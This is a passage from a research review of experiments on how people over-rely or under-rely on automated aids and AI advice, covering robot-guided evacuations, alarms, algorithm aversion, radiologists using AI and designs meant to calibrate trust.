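In these simulations the participants were in no danger and the aid was text on a screen. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) used a staged fire to test whether people would follow a physical robot that had just performed badly. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and sometimes steered it into the wrong room and round in circles on the way.

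Once the volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had entered through, which was marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. The sample was small, but chance is a poor explanation for such a one-sided result. If only 79% of people who had seen the robot perform badly were willing to follow it, the probability that all 13 would do so is less than 5%.

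The researchers then tried other failures on smaller groups. Computerworld reports that five people followed the robot after seeing it break down. In another group, the robot directed people to a dark room piled with furniture. Two went where it pointed and two stayed beside it instead of leaving. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit.

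The main result is less clearly a case of over-reliance, because the robot's directions may not have been wrong. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the familiar way out led through a smoky hallway. A volunteer who gave no weight to the robot's record might reasonably have gone the same way. The instruction to enter the dark room was plainly bad, but only a few people received it.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that the volunteers might have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Most were college students, who might trust technology more than other people do. The researchers also suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, which is the only one of these explanations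 that would give much reason to worry about real fires.

The same research group had obtained the opposite result on a computer. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments in which people navigated a virtual maze and chose in each round whether to use a robot as a guide. Robinette reports that trust fell significantly after a single failure. The explicit choice may have made people think about the robot's record, which nobody asked participants in the smoky hallway to do. Other differences between the settings, such as the alarm and the robot's physical presence, could also explain the result.

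Alan Wagner, who worked on both studies, later wrote in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that researchers cannot assume laboratory results show how people would react to a real emergency. He called for experiments in real settings, with robots operating as they would in an emergency, but these are difficult to run. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes the group's return to simulation, this time with headsets. It lists questions the earlier work left open, including how attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and a robot's resemblance to a human affect people's decisions to follow it.

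### Does more automation make failures worse?

Designers can choose how much of a task to automate. A hospital system might only flag abnormal symptoms, or it might also diagnose the condition, recommend a treatment or administer the drug. Each additional step saves the staff work, but it may also leave them less prepared to take over.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the versions within each experiment from least to most automated, and used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently each outcome rose or fell with the ranking. Tau is +1 if an outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and around zero if there is no trend.

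The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is currently doing. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, for example from naming a probable fault to recommending a repair.

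The figure for performance after a breakdown comes from only nine of the 18 experiments. Tau also measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so an experiment with two versions can score −1 even if the difference between them is slight. The pooled figures are therefore evidence of a trade-off, but a designer cannot use them to judge whether the routine gains outweigh the occasional losses, which depends on how often the automation fails and how serious the consequences are.

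Few of the pooled experiments involved professionals doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot use data from one to predict performance in the other. Their doubts grew out of a long series of nuclear simulator studies, which they list in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018).

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. In some scenarios a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse and scored better on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning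 concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested a valve fault in the plant, while the procedure system itself kept working. An aid that still works during a plant fault could well help the crew deal with it. A proper test would have made the aid disappear or recommend a wrong step. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have detected a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

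Wickens and colleagues also disputed the awareness measure, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment. They objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings of how the automation affected them fit the lumberjack model, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave these less weight than the performance results.

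The simulator study provides little evidence about what happens when an aid breaks down or gives bad advice, so the objection about what failed seems decisive on that question. The study does provide some evidence on the practical question of whether automating a procedure leaves trained crews less able to handle faults in the plant. In this case it apparently did not. Wickens and colleagues accept that it remains open whether the trade-off holds for professionals in complex workplaces, and researchers have since argued about what should count as an automation failure.

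### Training people with failures

If people stop checking an automated aid because nothing goes wrong, it might help to let them see it fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 participants running a simulated process-control system and an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The researchers exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses during practice and only told the others that the aid might make mistakes. They recorded which readings each person consulted before accepting a diagnosis, so they could measure checking directly instead of inferring it from errors.

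People who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, but their checking was still incomplete. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked little, as the attention account predicts. However, many people who checked too little still avoided the error. The experiment had too few participants to establish that the training prevented people from following bad advice, which is the outcome that matters most.

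In a second experiment, Skitka tested simpler remedies on 144 students, who performed the flight tasks alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, a second learned that they had to, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

The explanation reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Telling people that they must verify had no clear effect, with an average of 3.31. The on-screen prompt and the second crew member made no significant difference either. None of the remedies reduced omissions, perhaps because a wrong instruction at least directs people to a gauge, whereas nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid misses. Even after the most successful training, people followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions,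 which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these participants were students, and those in Skitka's experiments had practised for ten minutes at most. They lacked the professional knowledge that gives a doctor, for example, a basis for doubting wrong AI advice, and they had no patient or passenger to worry about. Both differences could make over-reliance look more common in the laboratory than it is at work.

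Short sessions and frequent faults could also make experiments understate over-reliance. The aid in Skitka's experiment made 12 errors in about 67 minutes, and participants had been told to expect some. Equipment at work may run for months without a failure, which gives people far more time to stop checking it. A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands may see hundreds of harmless ones before a damaging one. An hour-long experiment also cannot reproduce the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

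Experimenters plant so many faults because a realistic experiment yields only one observation per person. After the first failure, participants expect another and are no longer surprised. If the true miss rate were 20%, estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 60 people for each version of the machine. Estimating it to within five points would take about 250, which is more nuclear operators than most research groups can recruit.

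## Laboratory experiments on under-reliance

Under-reliance takes more setup to measure than over-reliance, which an experimenter can test by planting errors and seeing who accepts them. For under-reliance, the machine has to be right, people have to be free to refuse its help, and the researcher has to know what they lose by refusing. John Lee, Neville Moray and Bonnie Muir created these conditions in simulated pasteurisation plants, where operators had to heat a liquid enough to make it safe. The operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers.

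### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

Even a brief fault in Lee and Moray's plant lowered trust for several trials, as their trust equation describes. If the fault continued, trust began to recover but did not return to its earlier level, according to a review of the experiment by Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Trust can recover while a machine is still faulty because operators can learn to compensate. In the equation, if output returned to normal while a 30% fault remained, trust would settle at about 6.0 out of 10, compared with 9.1 before the fault.

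Trust sometimes recovers faster than this. In a later driving experiment in the same review, trust dipped just after an automated car asked the driver to take over, then resumed rising as the car drove without error.

Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. An operator could therefore reject a working function because another function in the same component was faulty. Trust and use were closely correlated, and operators who distrusted the automation preferred to do the job by hand.

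Jieun Lee's replication with 12 students gave weaker results. Lee concluded that failures may have only a small effect on trust in this kind of task, although so small a group could easily hide a moderate effect. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), the published version, also differs from the original on how trust starts. The best predictor of overall trust was how dependable the machine seemed, whereas Muir and Moray had found that trust began with faith.

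Operators who lost trust in a controller did not always switch it off. More self-confident operators took over more readily, as Lee and Moray's second equation describes. In his thesis, Lee found that the personal bias in that equation matched operators' general attitude to automation. Operators checked a controller more often when they distrusted it, which gives them a chance to correct mistaken distrust as long as the controller is still running.

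*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports a clear case of under-reliance. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult. The rest continued manually, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Effort does not explain the difference, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command. Lee and Moray interpreted this as a bias towards persisting with manual control. Alternatively, operators who were struggling with the plant may have had no reason to think that the automatic controller would do any better.

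### Errors that people can see

The operators in these plants were choosing who should act, but visible errors have a similar effect when people choose between their own judgement and an automated aid's. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing an aid make errors they distrusted even reliable ones.

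Students trusted the aid more and relied on it more when they were told why it might err. The explanation was that the aid looked for human-like shapes, which shadows can also form. This happened even when the aid did not deserve the trust, which is not surprising, since students who know that shadows can cause errors still don't know how often they do. The explanation would be more useful for deciding which answers to doubt, because a student could look harder at slides with a lot of shadow.

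Errors do so much damage to trust partly because people's expectations are high. Someone who expects a nearly perfect machine will be disappointed by one that merely outperforms them. Failures also affect trust more than successes do, as in Guo and Yang's drone experiment. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this effect both in people's trust and in their checking of the machine.

People who get no feedback can underestimate an aid without seeing it make a confirmed error. Suppose a person is right about 80% of slides and an aid about 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 slides in 100, and the aid will be right about 18 of those. If the person assumes their own answers are correct, they will count all 26 disagreements as the aid's mistakes and conclude that it is right only 74% of the time.

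Some errors reduce people's trust in an aid more than others. Poornima Madhavan and two colleagues tested this in 2006 with a task in which people searched for targets with an aid's help. For some people, the aid made errors only on difficult trials. For others, it made errors on trials that people found easy, either alone or in addition to errors on difficult ones. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

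Missing an obvious target is a sensible reason to doubt a person's opinion of a faint one, but a weaker reason to doubt a machine's, because different tasks may be difficult for a machine. A language model that miscounts the letters in a word may still be right about a point of tax law, so a user who dismisses it for the miscounting could lose good advice. But an error on an easy task is often the only kind a user can recognise, and it does show that a fluent answer can be wrong.

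### False alarms and the 70% estimate

People are sometimes right to reject an aid. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 studies of automated diagnostic aids, such as alarms that alert an operator when a system has failed. Performance rose steadily with the aid's reliability and matched unaided performance at a reliability of about 70%. Below this, people performed better on average without an aid.

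This loss is a sign of over-reliance. Someone who ignored a bad aid would do about as well as someone without one, so people must have followed it too often or wasted effort on it. Reliability also mattered more when workload was high, which suggests that busy people relied on a poor aid to free their attention for other tasks.

The 70% figure is an average across experiments and would be a poor rule for buying equipment. Someone who is right 55% of the time could gain from an aid that is right 65% of the time, while an expert who is right 95% of the time might gain little from one that is right 80% of the time. The rarity of events also matters, because if one reading in 100 contains an event, a broken alarm that never sounds is still right 99% of the time.

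The effect of an unreliable alarm also depends on which errors it makes. In 2007 Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley tested Meyer's prediction that false alarms would weaken compliance with alarms but not reliance on silence. Thirty-two students did a tracking task in a flight simulation while an alarm helped them monitor a system. An alarm prone to misses appeared to affect only how far people relied on its silence. One prone to false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, and it harmed overall performance more.

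People's reduced trust in the alarm's silence is a clear case of under-reliance, because silence from an alarm with a low threshold is good evidence that all is well. People who keep checking the gauges anyway take attention away from the tracking task. They may have formed one overall opinion of the device instead of judging the reliability of its alarms and its silence separately.

However, Wickens and Angela Colcombe, who studied cockpit alerts about nearby aircraft, concluded in the same year that designers were justified in accepting more false alarms, because systems prone to misses appeared to be harmful. Their alerts gave four false alarms for every miss and still improved both accuracy and performance on the other task.

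In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used air traffic control records to study how professional controllers responded to 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false ones, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them late. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), adds that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often at centres with more false alerts.

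False alarms did less harm in the control centres than in the laboratory. This may be because controllers can see the traffic for themselves, whereas students in the laboratory were watching for faults they could not predict. Many controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. However, they complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise, which are presumably the ones where a warning would help most.

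Other systems have much higher rates of false alarms. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the US facilities that handle aircraft between airports. They based this partly on whether controllers responded, so the estimate can't be used to tell whether controllers wrongly ignored some alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African system to be false. The American finding that controllers still answer true alerts comes from centres where around half the alerts were real, and it may not hold where almost none are.

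### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists who study forecasting have also examined under-reliance, mostly without reference to alarms or process plants. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. In some, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done, and in others they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, which in some experiments were their own.

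Before choosing, some participants saw the model's forecasts and how far off they were. They were less likely to choose the model than participants who had not, although the model was more accurate than the person. This was true even of those who had seen the model beat the human forecaster. Participants tended to say that people were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That belief could justify keeping a human forecaster for many years, but it is a weak reason to choose one when the bonus depends on the next few forecasts.

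Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019, and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's position in the charts, then saw some advice and could revise it. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured its influence as

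weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, sees advice of 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, participants gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm.

Differences in design could explain much of the conflict. Most importantly, Logg's participants had no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, whereas Dietvorst's participants showed aversion after they had seen the model's errors. Dzindolet's students started with a high opinion of the aid and lost it once they saw mistakes. People may therefore show appreciation for an unfamiliar algorithm and develop an aversion to it after seeing it make errors.

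The form of the choice probably matters as well. Dietvorst's participants had to take one forecaster's answers entirely, while Logg's could move their own estimates part of the way towards the advice. Appreciation in Logg's sense means preferring algorithmic to human advice, so people can show it while using too little of either. For example, someone who gives advice a weight of 0.4 when it comes from an algorithm and 0.3 when it comes from a person shows appreciation, but would still choose their own answer if forced to pick one. They may also be under-relying on the algorithm, since the best weight for a very accurate one could be close to 1.

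Logg and colleagues also found that participants' preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. National security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Similarly, confident operators in the pasteurisation plant were the quickest to take over from the automation.

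### Radiologists and the two errors

People can consult a machine and respond to its reports, yet gain almost nothing from it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people judged whether a signal was present with an aid that gave a yes-or-no answer and estimated its certainty. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if half the trials contained a signal. Yet people with the aid performed nearly as badly as the least efficient methods of combining two opinions would predict, and they used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's judgments.

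A person who is right 69% of the time alone could reach about 94% by perfectly combining their own judgement with the aid's answers, compared with 93% by accepting every answer the aid gives. Participants would therefore have lost almost no accuracy by always accepting the aid's answer.

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues found a similar failure among professionals. They gave more than 225 radiologists chest X-rays to assess, with or without the predictions of an AI trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring said the AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. But seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

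The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's predictions, but they made two errors in combining these with their own reading. They treated the predictions as less informative than they were, an error called AI neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray and so repeated much of the same evidence.

A made-up case shows how the errors interact. Suppose that 5% of patients have pneumonia, and a shadow on one X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 30%. If both are reacting only to that shadow, the AI has added no information, so the right answer is still 30%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent will arrive at 78%. Giving the AI's evidence half its weight lowers this to 55%, which is still much further from the right answer than the 30% the radiologist reached alone.

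Now suppose the radiologist estimates the chance at 20%, but the AI's prediction is 1% and already accounts for everything the radiologist saw and more. The right answer is 1%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight will estimate about 10%, which is too high but better than 20%. The experiment found this pattern. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly that a patient did not have the condition, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

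Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct only one of the errors and could make the other, double counting, worse. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid both errors, it is usually better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist use the AI. Moehring also suggested training AI systems to focus on information the human is not already using, which would make the two opinions more independent.

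Under-reliance had a different cause in another experiment that Moehring described to Krass. Fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% sure, and when the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. This was mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence about right and undervalued the AI's. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might help the radiologists, but the fact-checkers would probably also need evidence of their own errors.

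### Missed help and misleading help together

Most of these experiments tested for only one kind of error, so they cannot show which kind is more common. *AI, Take the Wheel*, published in May 2026, measured both in the same people. Its 23 participants, all experienced quiz players, competed in teams across 24 games and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time, while an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

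Teams failed to use an AI's help in about 39 (3.9%) of the 998 cases in which their first answer was wrong and the right one appeared somewhere in an AI's output. They abandoned a right answer for an AI's wrong one in about 11 (1.7%) of the 666 cases in which their first answer was right. Both rates are approximate, because the two groups cannot overlap but total 1,664 cases, more than the 1,440 answers the study reports.

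The study concludes that under-reliance was the more common error, but this depends on which cases are counted. Teams could have missed good advice in all 998 cases used to calculate the missed-help rate. The misleading-help rate is based on 666 cases, but in at least 359 of them the team could not have been misled, because both AI teammates gave the same right answer as the team. Excluding those cases raises the misleading-help rate to at least 3.6%, almost the same as the missed-help rate.

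Both errors were concentrated in particular situations, as the study's breakdown shows.

| Team's first answer | Error | When an AI agreed with the first answer | When no AI agreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with the right answer available | Missed help | 64.5% of 31 cases | 2.0% of 967 cases |
| Right | Misled | 0.5% of 604 cases | 12.9% of 62 cases |

About half of the missed help came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer. Teams missed help far more often when they were confident in a wrong answer (16.9%) than when they were unsure (1.1%). The overall rate is low in large part because 820 of the 998 cases involved unsure teams, which often had no answer of their own to defend and so could easily accept help.

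On another type of question, where the first player to buzz in answers for the whole team, an AI could answer without anyone checking it. Teams could mute it for the rest of the game if they thought it would lose them points. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting, and together they captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of the mutings came too late, after the AI had had chances to lose points, and 18% came too early. The early ones were further from the best moment, by almost ten questions on average in a game of 20.

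## Experiments on machines that show how reliable they are

The quiz teams had to learn from lost points that an AI teammate had become a liability, and they usually muted it too late. A display of the AI's reliability might have saved them some of those points. Unlike a display of a machine's plans and next actions, a reliability display only helps people decide how much weight to give an output. It could raise or lower reliance overall, so that people accept more right and wrong outputs, or fewer of both. Or it could make reliance more selective by widening the gap between the share of right outputs and the share of wrong outputs that people accept.

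An overall reliability figure, such as "right 80% of the time", is the same for every output. It can help someone decide whether to use the machine at all, but deciding which outputs to doubt requires information about the individual case.

### Live confidence in the cockpit

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Bad advice can be dangerous because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite recovery actions. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continuously updated display of its confidence.

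Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. The reversals are the best evidence that these pilots relied on the aid selectively. Fewer stalls alone would be weaker evidence, because if the other pilots relied on the aid too much, anything that made them generally warier could have prevented some stalls.

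The researchers told the pilots that the aid used a neural network, but this was a cover story, according to *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 trust experiments. Experimenters who simulate an aid can choose how closely its displayed confidence follows its accuracy. The result therefore shows what pilots can do with a good confidence signal, but not whether a real aid could supply one.

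### Alarms with more than two levels

A graded alarm is a simple confidence display. It might show yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one, whereas a binary alarm only sounds or stays silent. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), tested graded alarms on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. After an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, and the alert was their only information.

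The alarms were equally sensitive, and each gave 68 alerts, of which 43% were true. The ordinary alarm showed every alert in red. The three-level alarm divided them into 16 red alerts (88% true) and 52 yellow ones (29% true). The four-level alarm kept the same red alerts but split the rest into 18 amber ones (50% true) and 34 yellow ones (18% true).

Students with the ordinary alarm answered 38 of the 68 alerts. Those with a three-level alarm answered all 16 red alerts and 12 of the 52 yellow ones. Those with a four-level alarm answered all the red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones and one of the 34 yellow ones. Because students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, these counts imply roughly the following results.

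| Alarm | Alerts answered | Faults repaired | Unnecessary repairs | Faults ignored despite an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 | 16 | 22 | 13 |
| Three levels | 28 | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| Four levels | 29 | 20 | 9 | 9 |

The graded alarm made the students' responses more selective. It significantly reduced unnecessary repairs, but there was no significant difference in missed faults, which are usually the more dangerous error. The students had little reason to treat missed faults as worse, since they lost the same number of points for either error. Under that scoring, the best response to the ordinary alarm was to ignore it completely, because most of its alerts were false.

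The four-level alarm may have worked because students treated it like a plain alarm with a higher threshold, rather than because of its extra detail. They answered most red and amber alerts and almost no yellow ones. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) therefore added a plain high-threshold alarm to the comparison. Both this alarm and the four-level one helped people separate real faults from false alerts better than a plain low-threshold alarm did. The high-threshold alarm also led to the fewest missed faults of any design, even though the device itself missed more, which fits the earlier arithmetic of ignored alarms.

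### A cue for misplaced trust

People can ignore a reliability display once they have settled into a habit. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested a cue that appeared only when a person's behaviour suggested too much or too little trust. Seventy people guided a simulated drone past 24 checkpoints on a road. At each one, they chose whether to check an image for potholes themselves or leave the inspection to the drone. An indicator always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was, but participants never learned whether an inspection had been correct.

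The detection method compares three probabilities: that the automatic inspection will succeed, that the person's own inspection will succeed, and the person's estimate of the first, which represents their trust. The two kinds of misplaced trust are then:

- too much trust: estimated automatic success > manual success > actual automatic success
- too little trust: estimated automatic success < manual success < actual automatic success

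A system cannot directly observe how well someone expects the drone to perform, but if they choose automatic inspection, it can infer that they expect the drone to do better than they would. That choice counts as a sign of too much trust if the drone is worse, and choosing manual inspection counts as a sign of too little if the drone is better. To avoid reacting to a single choice, the system showed the cue "This choice might not be a good idea" only if the current choice and at least one of the previous two pointed to the same error.

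The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm, which is no better than chance. In a preliminary test, 32 other people inspecting by hand were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a storm. The best policy was therefore to use the drone in good weather and inspect by hand in a storm. The weather changed after every eight checkpoints. The table shows how often people inspected by hand.

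| Group | First eight | Middle eight | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good: no cue | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good: cue | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm: no cue | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm: cue | 45% | 22% | 71% |

People who started in good weather and had no cue barely changed their behaviour when the storm arrived, despite the indicator on their screens. Those with the cue inspected by hand much more during the storm and returned to the drone afterwards, so the cue did more than make them generally cautious. But they still left half of the storm inspections to the drone, which was then no more accurate than chance.

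Okamura and Yamada concluded that the cue corrected both over-trust and under-trust and improved performance. However, they tested for changes within each group, not for differences between the groups with and without the cue. In the first storm after good weather, the cue group inspected by hand 22 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of about 21 points based on the reported standard errors. In good weather after a storm, the difference was only 10 points, with a similar margin. The evidence that the cue corrects over-trust is therefore borderline, and the evidence that it corrects under-trust is weak.

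The method also requires the system to have data on whether the person or the machine is better at the current task. In this study, the experimenters had set the drone's accuracy and measured manual accuracy beforehand. A system with that data could assign each inspection to whichever was better, much as Agarwal and colleagues suggested for X-rays. A cue makes more sense if the estimates are uncertain, or if the person has other reasons for their choice, such as a heavy workload.

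### Explanations that persuade

Explanations might help people rely on an AI more selectively by exposing its bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to test this with AI systems about as accurate as they were. Most earlier studies had used an AI that was much more accurate than people, so anything that made people agree with it more would have improved their performance.

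Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question. Everyone who judged reviews learned after each one whether they were right.

With the confidence score alone, people judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people without help. With an added explanation of the AI's answer, they judged 88% correctly, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which suggests that they mostly persuaded people to agree with the AI. For book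 reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to people.

The confidence score was already useful. The AI got about 24 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident right, compared with 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted every confident answer and judged the other reviews without the AI, with 82% accuracy, would get about 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%. People who saw the score also achieved 89%, although they may have done so in another way.

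Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Since 72% of those answers were right, people who were generally reluctant to accept them would have rejected good advice as well as bad.

Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which showing people more of a model's workings made them worse at detecting and correcting its errors, possibly because they had too much to take in.

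### Making people think first

If people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, they may need a reason to read it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. One required them to decide before seeing the suggestion and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

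The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases and explained its suggested replacements. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The figures for cases where the AI was right are approximations calculated from the others, which the study reports.

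| Outcome | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs that made people think cut over-reliance by a quarter, but they did not significantly improve overall accuracy, because people also seem to have benefited less from right suggestions. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a loss of about 5 percentage points when it was right almost cancelled out a gain of 19 points when it was wrong. People relied on the AI more selectively, but they would have gained noticeably only if wrong suggestions had been more common or had done more harm. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

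Participants found these designs more complex than the simple explanations. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by customer ratings might pick one that encourages over-reliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped everyone else. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both ingredients right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort, while the rise from 3% to 6% among everyone else was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove.

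These results combine all three designs, whose results did not differ significantly. The experiment does not establish the effect of deciding first by itself, which later trials with doctors test more directly.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) give a different reason why explanations so often fail. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that in many experiments checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading an argument about a passage can be as much work as reading the passage.

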